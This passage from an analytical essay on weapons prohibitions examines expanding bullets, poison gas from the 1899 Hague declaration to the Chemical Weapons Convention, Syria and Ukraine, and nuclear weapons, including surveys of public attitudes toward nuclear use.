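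States have ended up roughly where Russia began, with a partial rule that depends on the intended target. The partial rules for submarines and bombers broke down in war, but this one has survived, probably because a rifleman gains so little by breaking it. Its effect is modest, though, because a machine-gunner may still hit a man with a round meant for trucks. The rule affects the rifle ammunition armies buy more than the wounds soldiers receive.

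### The dum-dum bullet

An expanding bullet has a soft or hollow tip, or a hard casing with cuts in it, so that it flattens when it enters the body. The flattened bullet makes a larger wound, transfers more of its energy to the body and is less likely to pass through.

For much of the nineteenth century, expanding bullets were ordinary, because armies fired soft lead that flattened on impact. In 1874 Sweden proposed treating these bullets like exploding ones, since the wounds were similar. According to Trobec, the proposal failed because switching to harder metal would have been too expensive. Smokeless powder later put so much force on bullets that the lead needed a full metal jacket, and jacketed bullets generally kept their shape and left smaller, cleaner wounds. By the 1890s, armies had already paid to switch to jacketed bullets for reasons unrelated to humanitarian concerns.

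British troops in colonial wars complained that the new bullets went straight through attackers without stopping them. In 1895 the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta began modifying the bullets to expand, and British forces used expanding bullets in India and Sudan. Reports of the wounds caused an outcry in Europe. Paul von Bruns, a German surgeon, fired soft-nosed bullets into animal carcasses and published the gruesome results. British critics replied that he had used German-made hunting ammunition, not the dum-dum.

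The Swiss and Dutch delegates raised the issue of expanding bullets at the Hague conference of 1899, although it was not on the Russian programme. The conference produced a declaration forbidding bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", as well as one against gas shells. Like the 1868 declaration, the one on bullets applies only to wars among its parties.

Britain and the United States voted against the ban on expanding bullets. Sir John Ardagh, for Britain, argued that soldiers needed them against "savage races" who kept charging after an ordinary bullet had gone through them. William Crozier, for the United States, objected that nobody had shown the dum-dum to be needlessly cruel. The two delegations also warned that armies would adopt larger calibres to make up for the lost stopping power. The colonial argument may have been partly a cover, since British diplomatic papers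 suggest that the government also wanted to be able to use the bullets in Europe, where its small army might have to fight much larger ones.

Britain nevertheless returned to ordinary bullets for the Boer War and joined the declaration in 1907. Its military advisers had recommended joining only if the ban was universal, because they did not want to face an enemy whose bullets stopped men better than their own.

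Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, write that states have widely adhered to the ban. They knew of alleged violations but of no proven ones. Allegations were common in both world wars. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, reproduces a German postcard from about 1916 that accuses Germany's enemies of using the "infamous" dum-dum. Such accusations are poor evidence of use, since an ordinary rifle bullet that tumbles or breaks up can leave a similar wound. For the same reason, the lack of proven violations does not mean that there were none.

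### Whether the horror lies in the wound or the setting

Hunters and police forces around the world lawfully use expanding bullets. Abbenhuis notes that the bullets became commonplace after 1899, while "dum-dum" became a term used to condemn people who fired them in war or other controversial settings.

The wound alone does not easily explain the horror, because police may inflict it and soldiers may not. The wounds differ, since police mostly fire pistols, whose bullets carry much less energy than a rifle's, but the purpose of the injury differs more. A police officer often fires at close range at someone who is about to hurt others, with bystanders nearby. A bullet that stops the attacker at once and stays in his body protects those people, so the extra injury is not useless.

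Scharre and Lamberth call the military ban "strange" because the larger wound also has a purpose in war, which is to incapacitate the target. The United States, which never joined the declaration, considers expanding bullets unlawful only if they are designed to cause unnecessary suffering. It cites police use of these bullets as evidence that states do not regard them as inherently inhumane.

The identity of the victim mattered too. Friedrich von Esmarch, a German surgeon who appealed to the conference for a ban, thought expanding bullets were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians" but deplorable in a European war. Some British writers replied that a bullet could not be acceptable for use on black men and wrong for use on white ones. The conference made a version of Esmarch's distinction law by protecting only the parties to the declaration. This excluded enemies who could not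 retaliate in kind, which suggests that Europe's governments had agreed to reciprocal restraint and did not yet share a taboo against the weapon.

The cruelty of the wound started the outcry, but the victim's identity and the purpose of the shot decided whether governments found it intolerable.

### Sawback bayonets and undetectable fragments

In the First World War some German soldiers, many of them engineers, carried bayonets with saw teeth along the back edge. The teeth were for cutting wood, but they looked designed to tear flesh, and Allied propaganda presented them that way. No treaty named the weapon. Soldiers came to believe that the enemy would kill any prisoner caught carrying one, and in Erich Maria Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front*, experienced men take the bayonets away from recruits for that reason. A novel is weak evidence that such killings were common, but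 the fear alone was a good reason to get rid of the bayonet. The German army stopped using it in 1917. It lost very little by doing so, because an ordinary bayonet stabbed just as well and a separate saw cut wood better.

The first protocol of the CCW, from 1980, bans any weapon whose "primary effect" is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, such as splinters of glass. A surgeon has to cut into the patient to search for them, so the weapon keeps causing harm after the soldier reaches hospital. Watts found no record of significant disagreement in the negotiations, and by 2015 the protocol had 115 parties. States can also keep weapons that merely contain plastic parts, because injuring with undetectable fragments is not their primary effect.

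### Whether anyone wanted these weapons

A sceptic could object that all these bans held only because nobody wanted the weapons, and that horror and restraint played no part. The objection is correct for undetectable fragments. No army is known to have deployed them widely, they offered no special advantage, and states would probably have behaved the same way without the protocol.

The objection is weaker for exploding bullets. Several armies had developed them by 1868, and Fosbery thought every army would inevitably adopt a bullet like his. But states banned them before they were widely used, so it is hard to know how much armies would have valued them for use against people.

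Expanding bullets are the best evidence against the objection. Most of the governments that voted for the ban gave up little, since Britain was almost alone in using the bullets in war. But Britain wanted them, and its advisers feared that enemies would use them. Police preference for expanding bullets also suggests that they stop people more effectively. Yet armies that could have made them in huge numbers generally did not use them in either world war.

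The sacrifice was small, however, because an ordinary rifle bullet is usually enough to put a man out of action, and a jacketed bullet penetrates cover better. The American military also notes that expanding bullets can make a weapon malfunction. Their utility was therefore low but not zero, and the claim predicts that a ban will hold under those conditions.

The exceptions have appeared where the bullets are most useful. American forces have used them in hostage rescues and some counterterrorism operations, where a bullet that passes through its target may kill someone else. Watts sees a growing number of exceptions as a sign that the rule is under strain, while Scharre and Lamberth still consider the ban largely successful. The evidence so far better supports the second view, because the exceptions have not spread to ordinary combat.

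States have been much less willing to restrict the bullets they rely on. At preparatory meetings for a CCW review conference between 1997 and 2001, they rejected a plan for an international centre to test the wounds that bullets cause and kept small-calibre bullets off the conference's agenda. A bullet that tumbles in the body can do as much damage as one that expands, but the 1899 declaration does not cover it.

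## Poison gas

Governments have outlawed poison gas three times, with different results. In 1899 they renounced gas shells, but by 1915 European armies were using gas against one another. In 1925 they banned all use of gas in war, and the main armies of the Second World War hardly used it. In 1993 they agreed to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors, and almost every country has since joined the agreement. Gas became deadlier over that period, which made it more horrifying but also potentially more useful.

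### A ban on a weapon nobody had

The parties to the 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Like the same conference's declaration on expanding bullets, it applied only to wars among its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined the war.

No army had developed a gas shell yet. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* says the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered much. Watts explains that the United States stayed out because nobody knew what gas would do or whether armies would need it. Britain joined only in August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907).

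The ban was unusually broad in that it forbade using gas shells against soldiers as well as civilians. But it covered only shells whose sole purpose was to spread gas. A shell that also scattered steel fragments was arguably lawful, and so was gas released in some other way.

### Ypres

France used tear gas grenades in the war in August 1914. French police had already used them to catch a gang of bank robbers, but in open country the gas dispersed too quickly to be effective. Germany did not want to miss out on a valuable weapon, so in October it fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at British troops, and in January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions. Neither attack had any effect. The one against the Russians failed because the gas liquefied in the cold.

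On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, and many others fled in panic. It also killed or injured many Germans. The attack opened a gap in the Allied line that Germany failed to exploit, partly because its own men were reluctant to walk into the gas.

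France and Britain protested that Germany had broken the law. Germany replied that the declaration banned only projectiles and that it had used canisters. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct but clearly contrary to the spirit of the ban, and point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men to pieces with artillery.

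The utility that Germany saw in gas at the time explains its decision well. The war had reached a stalemate, nobody knew how much gas could achieve, and it seemed worth trying. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear.

Retaliation was also slow. Britain had no gas ready in April and first retaliated in September, at the Battle of Loos, where some of its chlorine blew back over its own men. In the repeated game described earlier, such a delay makes breaking the rule more tempting. For the illustrative weapon with a large advantage, restraint lasted if a government's weight on the next round was at least 0.63. If a round is a month and the enemy needs five months to retaliate, the required weight rises to the fifth root of 0.63, about 0.91.

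Both sides were soon firing gas from artillery and mortars and had stopped pretending to follow the declaration. By the end of the war they had fired about 66 million gas shells and developed 21 toxic agents, including phosgene, which was 18 times as toxic as chlorine. Gas affected more than a million soldiers but killed only about 90,000 people, or roughly one for every 700 shells. They made up less than 1 percent of the war's 17 million dead. Masks kept most soldiers alive, and gas had little effect on the war's outcome.

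Watts mentions a more favourable view of the 1899 ban, that it helped keep both sides from using gas for a considerable part of the war. The chronology gives this limited support, since France used tear gas within weeks of the war's start and Germany used lethal gas less than nine months in, once it had found a way to deliver it.

### The Geneva Protocol

After the war some officers wanted to keep gas. Amos Fries, who led the US Chemical Warfare Service, called it a weapon that "civilized nations should not hesitate to use". At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised that the only practicable limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities and other large groups of noncombatants. Similar restrictions on use later failed to protect cities from bombers. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a complete ban on using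 gas first.

The Washington treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol prohibited "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war regardless of how an army delivered them, which closed the loophole Germany had used at Ypres. It also banned bacteriological warfare.

The protocol only banned use, and many states joined with reservations. France, for example, declared that the protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would stop binding it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. For these states, the protocol was in effect a mutual promise not to use gas first.

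The United States did not join the Geneva Protocol until 1975. When the Senate debated it, Senator David Reed objected that it would stop Americans from gassing "the next savage race" they fought and force them to use bayonets and shrapnel instead. He argued that gas would only blind such enemies for an hour or so, until the Americans could disarm them.

### Why the armies of the Second World War held back

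In 1939 all the major powers had chemical weapons. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each stored tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They bombed cities and sank merchant ships without warning, but they made no significant use of gas against one another. German and Polish troops used it in a few isolated incidents, perhaps by accident or without orders. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust.

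Scharre and Lamberth's main explanation is low military utility. In 1915 gas was an unknown weapon that might have ended the stalemate, but by 1939 governments knew that it would not change the outcome of a battle between protected armies. Britain's plans to resist a German invasion partly support this explanation. The planners preferred explosive bombs for attacking troops on the beaches and intended to save gas for ports that the Germans had captured, where the dockworkers would have no masks.

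Those plans also show that gas still had uses. Price and Tannenwald argue that military experts never agreed gas was useless, and that many armed forces rated it highly. Price and Tannenwald also think gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands.

Gas also hampers soldiers by forcing them into protective equipment. Watts cites a study that found that chemical protective clothing limits dexterity, mobility, communication and endurance. In another, soldiers made 17 to 23 percent more mental errors after wearing it for seven hours in the heat. These studies tested modern suits rather than the masks of 1940, but masks had already hampered soldiers in the First World War.

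If only one army uses gas, it therefore gains something even against well-protected troops. Once the enemy replies with gas, both sides have to fight in masks and much of the advantage disappears. Low utility is not fully separate from fear of retaliation. Gas offered the main armies little partly because each knew that the other could answer in kind, and this time quickly.

Fear of retaliation also explains some of the exceptions. Japan used gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with. Price and Tannenwald object that the United States did not use gas against Japan even though, in their view, there was no threat of retaliation.

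The Pacific war weakens the case that fear of retaliation fully explains why the United States did not use gas, but it does not show that a taboo restrained the Americans. Japan had gas and was using it in China, although it could not have reached American cities with it. Until May 1945, an American gas attack in the Pacific might also have led Germany to use gas against Britain. The United States considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan, but Japan surrendered first.

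Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments feared gas more than firebombs, which both sides used and which killed far more civilians. One answer, based on Schelling's idea of a focal point, is that "no gas" was a conspicuous limit, partly because two treaties had singled gas out. On this account, the ban mattered even if leaders had no moral objection to gas, because it gave them a line at which to stop.

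Price and Tannenwald think morality also mattered. They report that historians widely agree on three causes: each side's warnings of retaliation, abhorrence backed by public opinion and the protocol, and armies that were not ready to wage gas warfare. They trace the lack of readiness to legal and moral opposition, which had kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon.

If horror at gas led armies to expect never to use it, horror also reduced its military utility, because an army trains less with a weapon it expects never to use and so gets less out of it. Utility and horror would then not be independent causes of the ban's success, and a low estimate of gas's utility in 1939 may partly reflect that success.

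Even so, there was not yet a taboo on gas in the strict sense. Britain made plans to use it first and the United States considered doing so, so their leaders were still weighing its advantages and drawbacks. Fear of retaliation best explains why armies that both had gas did not use it on each other, and the treaties helped by making the limit clear.

### How gas acquired its special horror

Gas killed fewer people in the First World War than artillery did, and masks gave soldiers more protection from it than they had from most new weapons. Price and Tannenwald conclude that its unique stigma does not follow from its effects. They describe the stigma as the product of history, including a good deal of luck:

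1. The delegates of 1899 banned gas shells because they expected the ban to have little significance.
2. After the First World War, chemical companies and officers in the gas services of Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas. The companies wanted tariffs against foreign competition, and the officers wanted to save their departments. Opponents of gas painted the same frightening picture, and the scare led to new demands for a ban.
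3. Delegates in the 1920s accepted a ban because they believed they were only repeating the rule of 1899. Without that rule, Price and Tannenwald think, they would probably not have agreed.

Each ban then became a reason for the next, and fewer people remembered how accidental the first had been. In 1915 Germany openly argued that gas was no worse than artillery, and Senator Reed later argued that it was kinder. Italy made no such argument when it gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, nor did Iraq in the 1980s. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, when it claimed a right to defend its territory while professing support for the general rule against gas.

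In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that states helped to mark gas as aberrant by hiding their use of it. He also says that people became used to pictures of civilians killed by aerial bombing but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

Price and Tannenwald may, however, underrate the role of the weapon itself. Watts points out that people have long reacted to gas as they do to poison, which had been prohibited for centuries. He quotes the memoir of a First World War soldier who thought that gas harmed the body less than people imagined and the mind more. A shell burst was over in an instant, the soldier wrote, while gas lay for days in low places "waiting for the unwary". This is a reason, independent of any treaty, to fear gas more than its death toll would suggest.

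Luck and lobbying probably explain why states banned gas when they did and why the ban was complete. They explain less convincingly why people so readily believed the worst about gas.

### Who gets gassed

Since 1925 the best-known chemical attacks have had similar victims.

| War | User of gas | Could the victims reply in kind when the attacks began? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | No |
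| China, from 1937 | Japan | No |
| Yemen, 1960s | Egypt | No |
| Iran–Iraq War, 1980s | Iraq | No |
| Syrian civil war | Assad's government | No |

Many of the victims, especially the civilians, also lacked masks and protective clothing. Scharre and Lamberth say that both sides used gas extensively in the Iran–Iraq War, but the evidence is much weaker against Iran than against Iraq.

The pattern fits both reciprocity and low utility. Gas is more useful against people without masks, and using it is safer when they have no gas to retaliate with. The wars in the table don't show which factor mattered more, because the victims usually had neither masks nor gas.

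Gas attacks are rare, even though defenceless enemies are common. Watts cites a count in which only six of the hundreds of armed conflicts in the twentieth century involved chemical weapons. Price and Tannenwald list wars in which a state did not use gas although its enemy could not have retaliated in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and France's war in Indochina. They also list Vietnam, where the United States used tear gas but not lethal gas.

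So something besides the threat of direct retaliation was restraining these states. It may have been a taboo, or it may have been the risk that the Soviet Union, which had chemical weapons, would retaliate on behalf of its allies North Korea and North Vietnam. Governments may also have seen too little benefit in gas to justify the diplomatic damage. But using gas would do that damage only because other people abhorred it, so horror probably contributed even where leaders were merely calculating.

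The stigma also did not protect everyone equally. The 1899 declaration excluded outsiders, and Italy defended its conduct by saying Ethiopia was not "worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, used the same distinction against Western critics, telling them they were judging from "a civilized continent". Price and Tannenwald infer that governments found gas less objectionable in colonial wars than in wars between industrial powers. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the people whom Europeans called uncivilised were generally also unable to retaliate.

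### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Iran–Iraq War renewed interest in a stronger rule, and the end of the Cold War made inspections politically possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 differs from the 1925 protocol in four main ways:

- It bans possession as well as use, and forbids states to transfer chemical weapons to anyone.
- It allows no exception for replying in kind.
- It requires states to destroy their existing weapons and factories.
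- It provides for inspections, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out.

The convention also forbids riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use them.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks by 2022, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023. Several armies had valued these weapons, but the largest powers had good substitutes. They could hit distant targets with accurate conventional weapons, and some had nuclear weapons to deter attack.

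Governments without such substitutes were more reluctant. Several Arab states objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. They defended possessing gas as a deterrent, but not using it. Gas was worth more to them because they had no nuclear weapons.

The convention also removed a source of restraint, because a country that has destroyed its gas can no longer threaten to retaliate with it. The ban now depends more on inspections, punishment by other means, and governments' own reluctance to use chemical weapons.

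### Syria

In August 2013 Bashar al-Assad's government carried out what Price (2013) described as the first large-scale chemical attack in 25 years. Syria had not joined the convention, but did so within weeks, under Russian and American pressure and to avoid air strikes by the United States and its allies (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

Price argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo, because both sides in the civil war denied responsibility and governments and the public were outraged. But Assad's forces used gas again after Syria had joined the convention and given up its declared stock. The outrage made chemical attacks riskier for Assad but did not stop him from considering them. Syria's denials show that he knew how others regarded gas, but he may not have shared their view.

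Syria had also hidden part of its arsenal. In 2013 it told the OPCW that it kept chemical weapons at 26 locations. In March 2026, more than a year after Assad's fall, the OPCW (2026) was still trying to resolve gaps and inconsistencies in that declaration. In May the Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites.

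Syria's new government is cooperating, and in July the OPCW restored the voting rights it had suspended in 2021. By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). But Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible. He told Arms Control Today that Israeli air strikes and the wider regional conflict have complicated the search (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The OPCW had to evacuate its team in March.

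Inspectors destroyed most of a hostile government's known stock but could not find the rest while that government remained in power. A ban on possessing a weapon that is easy to hide can greatly reduce arsenals without ensuring that they are gone.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

In Ukraine, chemical weapons are again being used in a war between two regular armies, mostly as tear gas. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW published three reports confirming that samples from the front contained CS, a common tear gas. CS is not lethal, but it irritates the lungs, skin and eyes (The Moscow Times, 2025).

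The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (June 2025) reconstructs one incident. On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of a small drone flying towards their dugout. They shot at it from about 30 metres away. It crashed and caught fire, and the guards found two gas grenades beside it. Two laboratories independently found CS or related chemicals in the grenades and the soil, and traces on the drone's frame. OPCW staff also interviewed witnesses and confirmed that Ukraine had handled the samples properly.

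The OPCW did not say who had sent the drone. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, it told its members that its task was to establish whether the grenades came from the front line, not who had supplied them.

In November 2026 Ukraine completed its own investigation, with help from the OPCW, into a tear gas attack in September 2024. It was the first such investigation to link the gas to Russian forces, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents since the full-scale war began and says troops needed medical attention in 3,000 of them.

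Russia rejects the findings. Its envoy to the OPCW called the Telegram post a fabrication, though 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia also says it regularly sends the OPCW evidence of Ukrainian chemical attacks (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*). The OPCW's procedures make the presence of CS very hard to dispute. The case against Russia depends more on Ukraine's evidence, but a drone carrying gas grenades towards a Ukrainian dugout is hard to explain except as a Russian attack.

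Tear gas is useful in trench warfare because it can force soldiers out of dugouts and expose them to other weapons. It is also the least horrifying chemical weapon, and police forces everywhere use it. The ban has therefore been broken with a weapon that has considerable tactical value and causes the least horror, while neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army is known to have used nerve gas in almost five years of fighting. The United States has accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, which Russia denies. If the accusation is correct, the violations extend beyond riot control agents.

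Ukraine could easily obtain tear gas and respond to Russia in kind, but Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that its forces do not use riot control agents against Russian troops. It depends on Western governments that support the convention, which gives it a strong reason not to use them, and Russia can expect that restraint to continue.

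## Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear and biological weapons could both kill millions of civilians. Nine states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Almost every state, including eight of those nine, has joined a treaty that bans biological weapons. Military utility explains this difference if nuclear weapons are much more useful to their owners than biological weapons would be. The Soviet Union's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it already had a vast nuclear arsenal when it agreed to give up biological weapons, and it then secretly built more biological weapons than any other country.

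### Why deterrence has blocked a nuclear ban

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority had taken control of nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. The talks failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

Nuclear weapons have since served mainly to deter attacks through the threat of unbearable retaliation. No other weapon poses a comparable threat, so nuclear weapons have great military utility even when nobody fires them. They help weaker states, such as Pakistan and North Korea, hold off enemies with stronger conventional forces. They can also protect an aggressor. Goddard and Larkin note in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) that Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats since 2022 to deter American and European support for Ukraine.

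A ban on possession would also reward cheating more as arsenals shrank. Ten hidden warheads make little difference between two countries that have thousands each. If everyone else had disarmed, the same ten would let their owner threaten any country without fear of a nuclear reply. Inspections would therefore have to be almost perfect, but inspectors in Syria could not find all of the country's chemical arsenal, which was much less valuable.

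In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether this was still true when a state's survival was at stake. Protecting the state's survival is the main reason governments give for keeping the weapons.

Most countries have agreed not to possess nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers, which promised to pursue disarmament, and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but far fewer have them even now. Scharre and Lamberth count the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite the violations.

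Many of the countries that stayed non-nuclear had American or Soviet protection, which made a bomb of their own less useful. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. It no longer had an obvious enemy to use them against, much like Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Its white government may also have wanted to keep the bombs from its successors.

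The United States and Russia have accepted limits on their numbers of nuclear weapons, which leave each side able to retaliate. Their last such treaty, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) points out that the two largest arsenals now have no formal monitoring for the first time in decades. Inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

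Nuclear weapons are the main example of weapons that horrify people but have not been banned, and Scharre and Lamberth use them to show that utility outweighs horror. Their argument assumes that people find nuclear weapons more horrifying than gas, as the number of people nuclear weapons could kill would suggest. But when Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, respondents on average found nerve agents more terrifying than nuclear weapons. A century of treaties against gas may have shaped those answers, but states may also have banned gas first partly because people dreaded it more.

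### The 2017 prohibition treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Parke (2026), in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, counts 101 signatories and parties. None of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. The United States, Britain and France boycotted the negotiations and said when the treaty was adopted that they did not intend ever to join.

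The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

The treaty has not led nuclear-armed states to reduce their arsenals. Goddard and Larkin note that nearly all of them are modernising their weapons, and Albertson, Amato and colleagues, writing for the Atlantic Council, say China is expanding its arsenal rapidly and secretively. But the treaty has given countries without nuclear weapons a way to declare the weapons illegitimate in themselves, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty tolerates five arsenals while disarmament talks are supposed to proceed.

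Supporters hope that this stigma will eventually influence the nuclear powers, as the stigma on anti-personnel mines has influenced some states outside the mine ban. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, report that most Americans favour eliminating nuclear weapons, which gives supporters some encouragement. But support for the treaty fell considerably when the researchers showed people statements against it from political leaders and other groups. A government that wants to keep its arsenal can therefore counter at least some of the public pressure to join.

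### Non-use without a ban

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. This restraint does not amount to a successful ban, because the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted no general rule against use, and most of them reserve the right to strike first. A complete ban on use would also weaken deterrence, since a country that had convincingly promised never to fire its nuclear weapons could not deter an attack by threatening to use them.

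Fear of retaliation, as in the repeated game described earlier, easily explains why nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons on each other. Their restraint towards enemies without nuclear weapons is harder to explain and is the main evidence for a nuclear taboo.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who also studied the stigma on gas, argues that revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki gradually grew into such a taboo. One of her main cases is the Korean War. As Goddard and Larkin summarise it, many in President Dwight Eisenhower's administration believed atomic weapons could stop the Chinese forces, but he held back because of how Americans and other countries would react.

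Other scholars think leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons by weighing the consequences. A nuclear strike may do little against scattered troops or guerrillas. The target may have a nuclear-armed ally, as North Korea and North Vietnam did. A strike would also set a precedent that other countries could follow, perhaps against the country that set it.

Korea is weak evidence for a strict taboo, because Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using the bomb, but it is better evidence that abhorrence made using it more politically damaging. Cold War wargames also support this second conclusion. Reid Pauly studied the records of games played by American officials and found that players worried about both retaliation and a reputation for warmongering.

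Goddard and Larkin distinguish the moral objection to nuclear weapons as such from the objection to killing large numbers of civilians. Small, accurate nuclear weapons could weaken the second objection while leaving the first intact. They might weaken deterrence, because the consequences of a smaller strike might seem less severe and make it more tempting, but they would also strengthen it, because a threat to retaliate with a small weapon is easier to believe. If such weapons prove as precise as their supporters expect, they will have more military utility and cause less horror, and according to the popular claim, that makes their use more likely.

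### Testing the taboo on the American public

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino tried to separate the nuclear taboo from judgments of utility. They had a sample of Americans read a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles. In the main comparison, both options would kill about 1,000 civilians, so a preference between them could not simply reflect the number of deaths.

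The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the story that varied the conventional strike's chance of success but kept the nuclear strike's at 90 percent.

| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Chance that the nuclear strike succeeds | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 90% | 39% |
| 45% | 90% | 51% |

Support for the nuclear strike, shown in the last column, rose by more than 30 percentage points as the nuclear advantage grew. It would hardly have changed if most people had ruled out nuclear weapons before weighing the benefits. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military utility. Those who opposed the strike did so largely because they feared it would set a precedent for other countries.

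The table also contains evidence of a stronger aversion than that conclusion suggests. When the options were equally effective, about four in five people preferred the conventional strike. Almost half still preferred it when it was only half as likely as the nuclear strike to stop terrorists from getting a nuclear bomb. The scenario was also unusually favourable to nuclear use, because the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and the nuclear strike killed no more civilians than the conventional one.

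Sagan and Valentino removed the second of these advantages in 2017. In their new scenario, the United States was fighting a ground war against Iran and could shorten it by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. More than half of the Americans they surveyed preferred killing 100,000 Iranian civilians to losing about 20,000 American soldiers. With Dill, they later found that people in Britain, France and Israel would also support nuclear strikes that were more effective than conventional ones, although support declined as the expected number of civilian deaths rose.

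In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) varied the military advantage of a nuclear strike in the Iranian story by giving 2,957 Americans different estimates of how many soldiers would die if the ground war continued. The United States was expected to win either way, but the strike would end the war sooner and, in most versions, prevent all further American deaths.

The share of respondents who preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8 percent when the story did not mention American deaths to 50 percent when it predicted 40,000 of them. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, the share rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Until projected American deaths reached 8,000, respondents were about as willing to kill 2 million civilians as 100,000. At least in this survey, horror did not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

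The sample came from a paid online panel, so the percentages are a poor guide to the exact level of national support. The comparisons between groups are more reliable because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Personal attitudes also made a large difference. People who agreed with at least five of eight statements the researchers treated as punitive, such as one supporting the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who agreed with one or none.

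Other researchers have found that support for nuclear strikes is easy to reduce. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the 2017 Iranian experiment with added questions about law and ethics. Goddard and Larkin quote the pair's finding that norms against targeting civilians had a "significant constraining effect" on American opinion. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that people became less willing to use nuclear weapons after reading a vivid description of the aftermath. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Sagan and Valentino's later research also found that attitudes shift with the arguments people encounter in the press.

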